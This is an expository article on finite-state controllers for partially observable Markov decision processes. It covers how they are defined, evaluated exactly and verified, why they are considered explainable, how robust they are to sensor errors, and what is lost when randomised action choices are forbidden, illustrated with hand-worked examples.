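# Finite-State Controllers as Explainable Policies: How Small a Controller Can Be and What It Costs in Performance

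## What is a finite-state controller?

A finite-state controller is a rule for choosing actions using a fixed, finite memory. It can be drawn as a small graph in which each node specifies, for every observation the agent might receive, which action to take and which node to move to next. The current node is the controller's only memory of the past. Researchers use these controllers mostly for planning problems in which an agent must act over many steps without fully observing its situation, such as robot navigation, machine maintenance or patient treatment. Some prefer them to neural networks because a person can read the whole graph and a program can compute exactly how well it performs.

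### Acting without seeing the state

The underlying model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. An agent that can see the state therefore doesn't need to remember the past. In the usual setting, where later rewards count for less, some rule that assigns one fixed action to each state does as well as any other rule.

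Often the agent cannot see the state. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a doctor with a new patient, whose first complaints are rarely enough for a diagnosis. The doctor can wait, order tests or operate. Meanwhile the disease may get worse, the wrong treatment may do harm, and every test has a price. Some of these actions are worth taking just for the information they provide.

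A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) captures this by adding a set of observations Z, which the agent receives instead of the states themselves, and a rule that relates observations to states. In the simplest version, each state produces one fixed observation, which several states may share. In the more general version, the sensors are noisy, and arriving in state s′ after action a produces observation z with probability O(z | s′, a).

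A policy is a rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, based on the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. Papers from formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems by computation, tend to call this a "strategy". The value of a policy is the quantity the designer wants to maximise, typically the expected sum of rewards, discounted at each step by a factor β between 0 and 1, or the probability of reaching some goal.

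Memory matters because the same observation can call for different actions at different times. A thermometer can show the same reading on the first day of a fever and after a week of failed treatment. A memoryless policy, which acts only on the current observation, would prescribe the same drug both times.

The obvious remedy is to store everything, and it fails quickly. With three possible observations there are about 3.5 billion observation sequences of length twenty, and a policy in the form of a table needs an entry for each one that can occur. The classical way out is to compress the history into a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything so far. If the belief is b, the agent takes action a and observation z follows, then Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

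b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) ÷ Pr(z | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state the system may have moved to, the factor in front weights that probability by how well the state fits the observation, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) includes an example small enough to follow by hand. A robot starts at random in one of four cells arranged in a square, with cells 0 and 1 in the top row and cells 2 and 3 below them, and has to reach cell 3. It observes y in cell 1 and g in cell 3, but it observes b in both cells 0 and 2, so it cannot tell those two apart. It can try to move up, down, left or right, and each attempt has a 0.5 probability of failing and leaving it where it was.

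Suppose the robot lands and receives b. Its belief is one half on cell 0 and one half on cell 2. It then tries to move down. From cell 0 it gets to cell 2 half the time, and from cell 2 it stays where it is, because a move into the outer wall has no effect. The next observation is certain to be b again, but the belief has shifted to one quarter on cell 0 and three quarters on cell 2. The robot's history therefore contains information that its current observation does not.

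The belief is as good as the full history for choosing actions in a standard POMDP. But a policy that maps beliefs to actions has to cover a continuous space, and the agent has to do a Bayesian update at every step.

Sometimes no finite amount of memory is enough for the best possible behaviour. Platzman's 1979 conference paper, *New Concepts in Nonlinear, Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Estimation and Control*, gives an example. Someone tosses a fair coin over and over. The player never sees the coin and learns only whether each toss matched the one before. At each step the player either guesses the current face or passes, and after a pass the next toss uses a biased coin (60 per cent heads, say). Since the matches link all the tosses, each biased toss adds a little evidence about the whole sequence. The aim is to maximise the long-run share of correct guesses. One optimal strategy is to pass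 whenever the step number is a power of 2 and guess the likelier face at all other steps. The share of correct guesses then tends to 1. No finite graph can follow that schedule, because the gaps between passes keep growing.

Platzman treats the case as somewhat pathological. If there is even a tiny chance that the matching signal is pure noise, the optimal strategy becomes a stationary alternation of measuring and guessing. But Bork and colleagues note that optimal behaviour on tasks without a discount or a time limit can require the entire history, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given policy is optimal for such tasks. A finite policy may therefore only approximate the best one.

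### Nodes, actions and updates

The finite-state controller is a different compression of the history. Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart (2012), in *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization*, describe the idea as a finite internal memory that retains the relevant bits of the past, with each configuration of that memory as one node. Following the definition in Bork and colleagues, a controller consists of four things:

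- a finite set N of nodes;
- an initial node n₀, in which every run begins;
- an action rule γ, where γ(a | n, z) is the probability of taking action a in node n on observation z;
- a node-update rule δ, where δ(n, z) is the node that comes next.

A controller is deterministic if γ assigns probability 1 to one action for each combination of node and observation, and randomised otherwise. Some definitions also allow the update rule to be randomised.

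A finite-state controller can also be seen as sorting histories into bins, one for each node. If the update rule is deterministic, any sequence of observations leads from n₀ to exactly one node. The controller treats all histories that end in the same node identically from then on, however much they differ. A controller with four nodes sorts infinitely many possible histories into four bins, and two bits are enough to record the current bin. Designing a good controller means grouping histories whose differences hardly matter for what to do next.

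Terminology varies. *Controller Abstractions*, a chapter in a 2022 textbook from MIT Press, uses "node" instead of "state" to avoid confusing the controller's memory with the state of the environment. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) uses "policy graph" for much the same thing as a finite-state controller.

A more important difference is what determines the action. In the definition above, the action depends on both the node and the current observation, which makes the controller a Mealy machine. In a Moore machine, the action depends on the node alone, and the observation only selects the next node. The two types can express the same behaviour, but not with the same number of nodes.

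The textbook chapter illustrates the Moore form with a baby that may or may not be hungry. The caregiver hears only crying or quiet. One node carries the action "ignore" and the other "feed". Crying always leads to the feeding node, and quiet to the ignoring node. The controller needs two nodes even though the policy has no real memory, since the caregiver just responds to the latest sound. A Mealy controller can express the same policy using one node with two instructions, to feed on crying and ignore on quiet.

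Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein show in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* that any Moore controller can be converted into a Mealy controller with the same number of nodes, by giving each node the same action for every observation. The best Mealy controller of a given size is therefore never worse than the best Moore controller of that size, and in many cases it is strictly better. Converting a Mealy controller into a Moore controller can require more nodes. They say that a policy that reacts only to the current observation needs one Moore node per observation but only a single Mealy node. The Moore figure is an upper bound for such policies, because observations that call for the same action can share a node. A deterministic reactive policy needs only as many Moore nodes as it has distinct actions.

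The same baby problem also shows what a second node can do when it holds a memory. In the textbook's example, a program optimised Moore controllers of fixed size. The best one-node controller ignored the baby for ever, because a single Moore node has only one action rule, regardless of the sound. With two nodes, the best policy was to ignore the baby until it cries, feed it once, and then go back to ignoring it, whatever the next sound is. A single Mealy node could not reproduce this policy, because the response to crying depends on whether the baby has just been fed. Adding a third node left the policy essentially unchanged.

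In the textbook POMDP, the first observation arrives only after the first action. This suits a Moore controller, whose initial node already has an action attached, but a Mealy controller needs an observation before it can act. Amato and colleagues solve this by adding an artificial starting state whose only sensible action yields a dummy observation and no reward. This delays everything by one step but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Bork and colleagues do much the same with a special initial observation for their robot.

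Papers also differ on which observation determines the next node. In *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017), it is the observation before the action, with the observation after the action as an alternative. The textbook's update rule also depends on the latest action. These choices rarely change what controllers can do in principle, but they change the number of nodes. Comparing node counts across papers therefore means little until it is clear that the papers use the same form.

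Any of these forms is more compact than a plan written out as a tree. A tree that branches on two possible observations needs seven nodes to cover three steps and 1,023 to cover ten. No finite tree can cover an unlimited number of steps, but a controller with two nodes can, because it can contain loops.

### From a graph to a number

At each step, the environment is in state s and produces an observation z, while the controller is in node n. The controller chooses action a with probability γ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ = δ(n, z). The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and produces a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The controller never computes a belief, and a deterministic controller needs only two table lookups per step.

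Once the controller is in place, no free choices remain in the system. The pair (s, n) fixes the probabilities for the next pair:

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = Σₐ γ(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a) if n′ = δ(n, z), and 0 otherwise

This is the induced Markov chain, a purely random process whose states are pairs of an environment state and a node. An environment with 100 states and a controller with 10 nodes give a chain of at most 1,000 pairs. (With noisy sensors the observation has to join the pair, or the modeller has to fold it into the state, and the chain gets larger.)

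The chain is what makes exact evaluation possible. Write V(s, n) for the expected discounted reward from the moment when the environment is in s and the controller in n. That value has to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next:

V(s, n) = Σₐ γ(a | n, z) · [ R(s, a) + β · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, δ(n, z)) ]

Each pair has one equation and one unknown. Everything on the right apart from the V terms is a known number, so the equations are linear and can be solved by standard methods. If the discount factor is below 1, there is always exactly one solution. The controller's overall value is the average of V(s, n₀) over the starting states, weighted by their probabilities.

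For deterministic controllers in the Moore form, Hansen (1998), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, gives the corresponding system. Each node has its own action a(n), and because the node update now waits for the next observation, the sum runs over observations as well:

V(s, n) = R(s, a(n)) + β · Σₛ′ Σ_z P(s′ | s, a(n)) · O(z | s′, a(n)) · V(s′, δ(n, z))

The solution gives each node a list of values, one per environment state. If the designer has only a belief b about the starting state, the value of starting in node n is the average of that node's values weighted by b, and the sensible initial node is the one with the highest average.

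Evaluating a given controller only requires solving a system of linear equations, even though no algorithm can, in general, find the best policy for a POMDP over an unlimited future. Hansen reports that there was no known way to directly evaluate a policy that maps regions of belief space to actions, so the map had to be converted into a controller first.

### The four cells by hand

The robot example is small enough to calculate by hand. Bork and colleagues give it a controller with a single node and the rule "right on b, down on y". Each attempted move counts as one step, there is no discount, and V is the expected number of steps to the goal, so smaller values are better. Because there is only one node, each cell has only one pair, and we can omit the node from the notation.

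The goal is cell 3, so V₃ = 0. From cell 1 the robot tries to move down. It spends one step; half the time it arrives, and half the time it is still in cell 1:

V₁ = 1 + 0.5 V₁, so V₁ = 2

Cell 2 has the same equation, since a successful move to the right ends in cell 3, and V₂ = 2. From cell 0 a successful move to the right ends in cell 1 instead:

V₀ = 1 + 0.5 V₀ + 0.5 V₁, so 0.5 V₀ = 2 and V₀ = 4

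| Cell | Observation | Action | Expected steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | right | 4 |
| 1 | y | down | 2 |
| 2 | b | right | 2 |
| 3 | g | none needed | 0 |

The robot is equally likely to land in any of the four, so the average is (4 + 2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2 steps, not counting the artificial first step that drops it into the grid.

One node is optimal here. Cell 0 is two successful moves from the goal, cells 1 and 2 are one move away, and each successful move takes two attempts on average. Even a robot that always knew its position could not average fewer than 4, 2 and 2 attempts from cells 0, 1 and 2. Cells 0 and 2 look alike, but moving right is a best move in both, so telling them apart would gain nothing. If they had required different moves, a deterministic controller with one node could not have chosen the right move in both.

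Extra nodes can even hurt if the controller uses them badly. Take a two-node controller that alternates on b, trying down in its first node and right in its second, and that still moves down on y. Assume again that moves into the wall have no effect. In cell 2 the equations are now

V(2, first) = 1 + V(2, second)

V(2, second) = 1 + 0.5 V(2, first)

with the solution 4 and 3. The same procedure for cell 0 gives about 4.67 and 4.33. Starting in the first node, the robot needs about 2.67 steps on average, and starting in the second about 2.33. Both are worse than the single node, which wastes no attempts on the wall. A one-node rule of "down on b" would be worse still, since a robot in cell 2 would push against the wall for ever. Its equation, V₂ = 1 + V₂, has no solution, and without a discount this is how a controller that never reaches its goal shows up in the algebra.

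In the example, the graph replaces a table that lists an action for each observation sequence. The table that Bork and colleagues start from covers sequences of at most two observations. The robot's moves can fail any number of times in a row, so it may receive b three or thirty times before anything changes, and a complete table would be infinite. The controller covers all of these sequences with two short instructions.

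### Where the idea came from

Finite-state controllers were first used in the study of POMDPs as a tool for calculation. Edward Sondik's 1971 Stanford dissertation contained the first exact algorithm for POMDPs, and in 1978 Sondik extended the work to unlimited horizons in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. Sondik's policies mapped regions of belief space to actions, and the algorithm converted them into controllers, exactly or approximately, only to evaluate them. Loren Platzman focused on memory in a 1977 MIT thesis, *Finite memory estimation and control of finite probabilistic systems*. According to Lovejoy's *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, Platzman initially proposed choosing actions from a finite string of recent actions and observations, found that reasonable results might need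 impractically long strings, and in 1981 generalised the string to "memory states" that could each represent many possible histories. Lovejoy knew of no further computational experience with that algorithm or with Sondik's.

In 1998, Hansen dropped the conversion and had the algorithm evaluate and improve the controller itself. In an earlier paper on the same method, *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hansen wrote that a controller is "easier to understand and execute" than a map from belief regions to actions. A controller is easier to execute by definition, since it runs without a belief. Hansen made the claim about understanding in passing and did not test it with readers, as the experiments measured computing time.

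## Why are these controllers thought easier to explain than neural networks?

The usual reason for preferring a controller to a neural network is still the one Hansen mentioned in passing, that a controller is easier to understand. But a person can understand a policy in several ways, and the arguments for controllers don't all concern the same one.

### Four meanings of "explainable"

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers on agents that learn from rewards by what they try to explain: the whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. The survey calls a policy "inherently understandable" if a reader can work out each decision from its form alone. State machines are in this class, as are decision trees, rules and short programs. The alternative is to leave the policy opaque and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc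 explanation.

That classification is based on the form of the policy. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues for judging explanations by what people can do with them, because asking people whether they understand an explanation yields only their opinions. A person might want to do at least four things with an explanation.

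One way to understand a policy is to follow all of it by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that decision trees extracted from neural networks are often still too large for people to understand reliably, even though every rule in them is explicit. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a deep tree.

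Explaining one decision is a smaller task than explaining the whole policy. A good explanation of why a robot just turned left, and what would have made it go straight, may need very little of the policy.

Predicting an agent's behaviour means knowing what it will do over the next stretch of time without working through every step. This is harder to test than it looks. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man and had to infer which action a decision tree would choose. They had the tree in front of them, so the task tested whether they could follow it. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between following a controller's rules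 and predicting its behaviour. After rewriting controllers as trees, the team could easily read off complete rules in English, for example that the agent first moves south and that its direction later changes to east, north and west, but they needed further work to see that the agent was going in circles.

Verifying a property of a policy means showing, for example, that it never enters a trap or that it reaches its goal with a probability of at least 0.95. A program can do this even if no one understands the policy. Saulières treats model checking, the branch of computer science concerned with such verification, as a neighbouring field of explainable reinforcement learning.

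All of these tasks are easy with the one-node controller for the four-cell grid. The robot goes right on b and down on y. If it went right, it did so because it saw b. From cell 0, it will keep trying to go right until it reaches cell 1, and then try to go down. It needs four steps on average from cell 0. With larger policies, one of these tasks can be easy while another is infeasible.

### The alternatives

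A recurrent neural network keeps its memory in a hidden vector, a list of real numbers. At each step it computes a new vector from the old one and the latest observation, and uses the new vector to assign a probability to each action. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a network is also a state machine, but one with infinitely many memory states. Usually no single entry in the vector stands for "the baby has just been fed", and two histories that call for the same behaviour will typically produce different vectors. The updates are also hard to follow. A vector of 64 entries is small by current standards, but updating it in a gated recurrent unit, a common type of network layer, takes 12,288 multiplications for the old vector alone, too many to trace by hand.

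In a list of history-action pairs, each row is readable, but there are far too many rows, and a row doesn't show which parts of its history mattered. The model checker Storm produces such lists when it solves a POMDP by exploring beliefs. Bork and colleagues report that these lists are even larger than the POMDP's state space. Storm also has to stop exploring somewhere, and for histories that go beyond that point, the list has poor actions or none.

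The third alternative comes from point-based solvers such as SARSOP, which improve a policy at a sample of beliefs. They output a set of value vectors, each with an action attached. Each vector has one number per hidden state, giving the value of a particular course of action if that state is the true one. To act, the agent updates its belief, averages the numbers in each vector using the belief as weights, and takes the action attached to the vector with the highest average.

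Value vectors can be explained in tiny problems, although Bork and colleagues consider them completely unexplainable. Suppose that ignoring a baby has the value −30 if it is hungry and −10 if it isn't, and that feeding it has the values −20 and −15. The expected values are equal when the probability of hunger is one third, so the policy is to feed the baby if that probability is higher. This kind of reading is no longer workable for larger problems. RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling, has 6,273 states on a seven-by-seven grid, so every value vector has 6,273 entries. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, built a 30-node controller from a SARSOP policy for this problem.

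### Reading and editing the graph

The most common argument for controllers is that a person can draw one and trace it by hand. The reader starts at the initial node, looks up the current observation, notes the action and moves to the next node. Azeem and colleagues prefer the Mealy form for this purpose because each edge shows the observation, the action to take and the node to go to next. In a Moore machine, the reader has to combine the edge's label with the node's.

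Azeem and colleagues also explain that the drawing leaves out much of the controller. Each node contains a whole memoryless policy, typically a table with an action for every observation, and each arrow between nodes may stand for a huge number of observations. In their running example, a mouse in a maze observes seven yes-or-no variables, such as whether it can go left, but the maze produces only seven distinct combinations of them. A machine with 20 independent yes-or-no sensors could produce more than a million. Every node would then need a table with about a million entries, and if the next node depended on both the current and the following observation, a second table with up to about a trillion. The drawing could still have only two circles and three arrows. Azeem and colleagues think the arrows are the more serious problem, because they don't show why the controller switches from one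 behaviour to another.

Controllers are also easier to follow because they run by table lookup, which a person can do exactly as the machine does. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* proposes measuring interpretability without human evaluators, by a policy's running time and memory consumption. Running time alone would be a poor guide for controllers, because a computer needs only one lookup at each step, even in a table with a million rows.

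Bork and colleagues add that a controller is easier to maintain and modify, though they do not test this. The claim is plausible because a person can change one entry in one node without altering the others, whereas most weights in a neural network affect many decisions. However, the new action applies after every history that ends in that node, and it may take the agent to places it never went before. In the four-cell grid, changing the optimal "right on b" to "down on b" can leave the robot stuck forever. To edit safely, a person has to know what the node is for, or at least recompute the controller's value afterwards.

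### Accounting for one decision

A node can also help explain why the agent did something, because it stands for a definite set of histories. In the two-node controller for the baby, the caregiver ignores a cry because it comes straight after a feed, which is exactly what the second node represents. A hidden vector may contain the same information, but someone would first have to find it.

The nodes of a computed controller don't come with such descriptions, however. Someone has to work out what the histories in a node have in common, and there may be no short answer. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) argue in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* that the obvious alternative, listing what the agent saw and which nodes it went through, can mislead. Their automata read a word letter by letter and then accept or reject it. A deterministic controller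 fits this description if we treat its observations as letters and let "accept" mean that it ends up choosing a particular action.

One of their automata accepts the word bbbbb. It reaches its accepting state after two letters and stays there, so the path suggests that the first two b's are the reason. Those two letters are sufficient, but the path doesn't show that the third b alone is also sufficient, since the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in third place.

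Cuartas Granada and colleagues therefore define explanations in terms of the word:

- An abductive explanation answers the question "why?". It is a set of positions whose letters guarantee the result, whatever letters stand in the other positions.
- A contrastive explanation answers the question "what would have changed it?". It is a set of positions where different letters could reverse the result while the rest of the word stays the same.

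Both must be minimal, which means that no smaller selection from the same positions would do.

Suppose an automaton accepts four kinds of word: abc followed by one or more d's; ab, then any letter from c to z, then one or more e's; b, then one or more c's, then da; and b followed by one or more c's. It rejects accc. One abductive explanation is positions 1 and 2, because no accepted word begins with ac. Another is positions 1 and 4, because every accepted four-letter word that begins with a ends in d or e. The two contrastive explanations are position 1, because changing it can give the accepted word bccc, and positions 2 and 4, because changing both can give the accepted word abcd. The third letter is in none of these sets, so it did not contribute to the rejection.

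To find one abductive explanation, the algorithm starts with every letter fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step it checks whether all words that match the remaining pattern still get the same result, and if they don't, it fixes the letter again. This is fast even for large automata, and the explanation can be short even when the graph is too large to understand. For example, an automaton that accepts a word of a's and b's if the tenth letter from the end is a b needs 1,024 states, because it has to keep track of the last ten letters. But for any word of at least ten letters, the tenth letter from the end is enough to explain the result.

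Finding all the explanations takes more computation, since their number can grow exponentially. In tests on automata with 10 to 2,500 states, including mazes and DNA patterns, the completed runs took about 20 seconds on average, but around 1,000 cases hit the ten-minute limit. On average, a word had 50 abductive explanations of 11 positions each and 255 contrastive explanations. A minimal explanation can therefore be long, and someone has to choose among many correct ones. As one remedy, Cuartas Granada and colleagues propose counting how often each position occurs in the abductive explanations. For accc, this gives the first letter a score of 1 and the second and fourth letters a score of 0.5 each. They tested the method's speed but not whether people find the explanations meaningful.

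When applied to controllers, the definitions allow any observation in a free position, but many observation sequences can never occur in a given POMDP. An abductive explanation may therefore include observations only to rule out impossible histories, and a contrastive one may describe a change that could never happen. Randomised controllers don't fit the definitions directly, because the observations alone don't determine the action.

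### Exact value and safety

The clearest advantage of a finite-state controller over a recurrent network is that it is easier to verify. The Markov chain that a controller induces is finite, so a program can compute the controller's value exactly. A recurrent network uses a vector of real numbers instead of a node, so its chain can have infinitely many states. Computing the exact value of such a policy is intractable in general, according to Hudák and colleagues, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation.

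Simulation is often good enough to estimate an average. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. Simulation is much worse at detecting rare disasters. If a policy causes an accident in one run in a million, then 10,000 simulated runs will contain no accident about 99% of the time.

For a controller, the probability of an accident comes from the same kind of equations as the value. Let p(s, n) be the probability of ever entering a trap when the environment is in state s and the controller is in node n. It is 1 if s is a trap and 0 if no path leads from the pair to a trap. For every other pair, with z as the observation in s,

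p(s, n) = Σₐ γ(a | n, z) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, δ(n, z))

A model checker builds the chain and solves the equations. To check only whether the agent can ever reach the trap, searching the graph of pairs is enough. Hudák and colleagues use the model checker Storm in this way to evaluate controllers they extract from neural networks. They also compute a controller's worst value over a finite set of POMDPs, for cases where the designer isn't sure which model is right.

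A controller can pass every check without anyone understanding it. One with 10,000 nodes could be as unreadable as a neural network. A parent can understand "feed the baby when it cries" at once without knowing its expected value. A model checker also checks only the properties that someone thought to specify, so it could prove that an agent never enters a trap while nobody notices that the agent spends most of its time going in circles. Finding out whether people understand a policy takes experiments with people, and only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper included a user study.

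### When the sensors are worse than the model

A proof about the induced Markov chain is only as good as the POMDP behind it. Cameras lose their calibration and sensors wear out, and then the observation probabilities in the model are wrong. Kraske and colleagues ask how wrong they can be. The designer supplies a controller and the largest acceptable loss of value, Δ. The algorithm then looks for the largest error ε for which

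value under the model − worst value with errors up to ε ≤ Δ

Here each probability O(z | s′, a) may change by at most ε. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and impossible observations must stay impossible.

A larger ε can never improve the worst case, so the algorithm can search by halving. If an error of 0.5 is acceptable, it tries 0.75, and if not, it tries 0.25. Twenty-four halvings give the answer to within one ten-millionth.

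The hard part is finding the worst case for a given ε, because there are infinitely many possibilities if the sensor errors may depend on the entire history. Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to let the errors depend on the current node, since the controller behaves the same way after every history that leads there. Because the controller has finitely many nodes, this reduces the problem to a finite Markov chain in which some probabilities can vary within a range. Computing the worst case then takes polynomial time.

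They also consider fixed errors, which must be the same whenever the state and action are the same. In their example, a rover faces a sandy corridor. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but it gets stuck in the other two combinations. It measures the size first and then the texture. Suppose the sand is large and angular. If the rover has measured the size correctly, it will enter the corridor when it reads "smooth". If it has mistaken the size for small, it will enter when it reads "angular". Errors that depend on the controller's node can make each reading more likely in the node where it does harm, while fixed errors have to favour one reading in both nodes. Fixed errors therefore do less damage, and the rover tolerates slightly larger ones (0.108 compared with 0.101) for a 10 per cent loss of value. They are also much harder to analyse. For the seven-by-seven RockSample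 controller, the computation took about six minutes with node-dependent errors and about three and a half hours with fixed errors, even though the fixed-error computation covered only 35 steps.

The tolerable error varies greatly between problems. The table shows how much error is tolerable when the errors may depend on the node. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent listens before opening one. The RockSample grid here is five by five.

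| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | RockSample | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.027 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 0.706 | 0.141 |
| 45% | 0.026 | 1 | 0.262 |
| 85% | 0.047 | 1 | 0.498 |

The Tiger controller can lose 5 per cent of its value if its listening accuracy is off by only 0.3 percentage points. The RockSample controller never loses more than about 35 per cent, however bad the sensors are, so its tolerable error reaches the maximum of 1.

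A designer can use such figures to choose between controllers. Kraske and colleagues compare two controllers that accept or reject machine parts, one designed for a measuring device with 99 per cent accuracy and the other for a device with about 90 per cent. With the device it was designed for, each accepts roughly one faulty part in a hundred. The second tolerates much more measurement error before it accepts too large a share of faulty parts. However, the method gives only one figure for the whole sensor model, so it does not show which reading most needs to be accurate.

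## Is a randomised controller harder to explain, and what is lost by forbidding chance?

Researchers who compute controllers automatically mostly prefer deterministic ones. In *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, Randour (2025) describes a general consensus that simple strategies are better because the resulting controllers are easier to conceive and cheaper to produce and maintain, and adds that simplicity tends to go together with explainability. Most of the field calls a strategy simple if it has a small memory and uses no randomness. Randour doubts that counting nodes is a good measure of simplicity. Forbidding randomness can also greatly reduce performance.

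### Why people want determinism

A deterministic controller has a definite reason for each action. If a robot turned left, it did so because it was in a certain node and received a certain observation, and it would turn left again after the same history. With a randomised controller, the last step of the explanation is a random choice. For example, the robot turns left 30 per cent of the time in this node, and this was one of those times.

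That kind of answer is hard to accept when the action affects a person. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) finds no reason to exclude randomised policies in most applications, but warns that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. According to *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019), people in medicine often despise randomised strategies, as do product designers, who want every copy of a product to have the same design.

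Determinism can also make a policy easier to write down. *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024) uses the model checker PRISM to compute a deterministic strategy for cleaning robots. Because time in the model always moves forward and the part of the environment that the robots can observe is deterministic, the strategy is a list with one action for each time step.

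A deterministic controller is also easier to audit. Given a log of the observations, an inspector can recompute its every action, and a single mismatch proves a fault. A working randomised controller that chooses between two actions with equal probability will choose the same one every time in about one of every 500 sets of ten choices, so the inspector needs a record of the random draws or a statistical test.

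However, a model checker can verify a randomised controller just as exactly, because the equations for the induced Markov chain already weight each action by its probability γ(a | n, z). Determinism does help with the search for a controller. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) considers only deterministic controllers with a fixed number of nodes, because no algorithm can solve the general problem, while the restricted one is NP-complete. A search may still take very long, but there are only finitely many candidates, and a computer can check each one quickly.

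How much harder a randomised controller is to explain depends on where it uses chance. Suppose it tosses a coin once, at the start, to choose between two deterministic controllers and never switches. Someone can explain each controller separately and add that a coin decides between them, since every action after the toss has a definite reason.

A deterministic controller with 10 nodes, 20 observations and 5 actions has an action rule with 200 entries, each of which is a single action. If each entry is a probability distribution instead, the reader faces 800 independent probabilities and can't see which of them matter. But a policy that randomises at every step can also be easy to describe, such as one that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin each time.

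### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, used a two-state problem to show how much reward a memoryless policy can lose by being deterministic. Both states give the same observation, and the agent has two actions, A and B. In state 1, A earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, B earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. The wrong action earns a reward of −1 and leaves the state unchanged. We assume that the agent never sees its rewards, that it starts in either state with probability one half, and that the discount factor is 0.9.

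A deterministic controller with one node can only choose A for ever or B for ever. If it chooses A, it loses 1 at every step once it is in state 2:

V(2) = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −10

From state 1 it gains 1 and is then stuck in state 2:

V(1) = 1 + 0.9 · (−10) = −8

The average is −9, and B for ever has the same value by symmetry.

Now let the single node choose A with probability p. After A, the system is always in state 2, either because it has just moved there or because it was there already. After B, it is always in state 1. At every step except the first, the system is therefore in state 2 with probability p and in state 1 with probability 1 − p, and the expected reward is

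p · [(1 − p) − p] + (1 − p) · [p − (1 − p)] = −(2p − 1)²

The first step earns 0 on average, because both states are equally likely. The discount weights of the later steps add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the controller's value is −9(2p − 1)². The best choice is p = ½, which gives 0. With p = 0 or p = 1, the formula gives −9 again.

A deterministic controller with two nodes can alternate between A and B. Its first action is right half the time and earns 0 on average. Every later action is right, because A leads to the state where B is rewarded and B leads to the state where A is rewarded. Its value is 0 + 9 = 9. No policy can do better, since the states cannot be told apart before the first action and no later step can earn more than 1.

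| Controller | Nodes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A for ever | 1 | −9 |
| Fair coin at every step | 1 | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 2 | 9 |

In the original version the payments are R and −R, so all these gaps grow without limit as R increases. Singh and colleagues pointed out that alternating between actions earns more than choosing by coin flip. They still proposed searching among randomised memoryless policies, because they wanted a learning method that needs no memory.

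In this problem an action is wrong exactly when it repeats the previous one, so the alternating controller is easy to justify. It chooses B now because it chose A last time. The coin's even odds can also be justified, since any bias would make repetitions more frequent, but this doesn't explain why it chose B at a particular step. Forbidding chance loses 9 points with a memory budget of one node. With two nodes it loses nothing, and the deterministic controller is both better and easier to explain.

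### Why a coin can replace memory

Tossing a fair coin at every step is equivalent to picking an infinite sequence of A's and B's at random. The value of 0 is the average over these sequences, whose values range from −9 (AAAA…) to 9 (ABAB…). An average can't be higher than the largest value in it. *Randomness for Free* (2010) uses this argument to prove that for every randomised policy in a POMDP with a single objective, some deterministic policy does at least as well.

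The deterministic policy may need more memory, though. It takes two nodes to produce ABAB… reliably, since a single node can produce it only by chance. So randomness can help a controller with limited memory, even though it can't help an agent that remembers everything.

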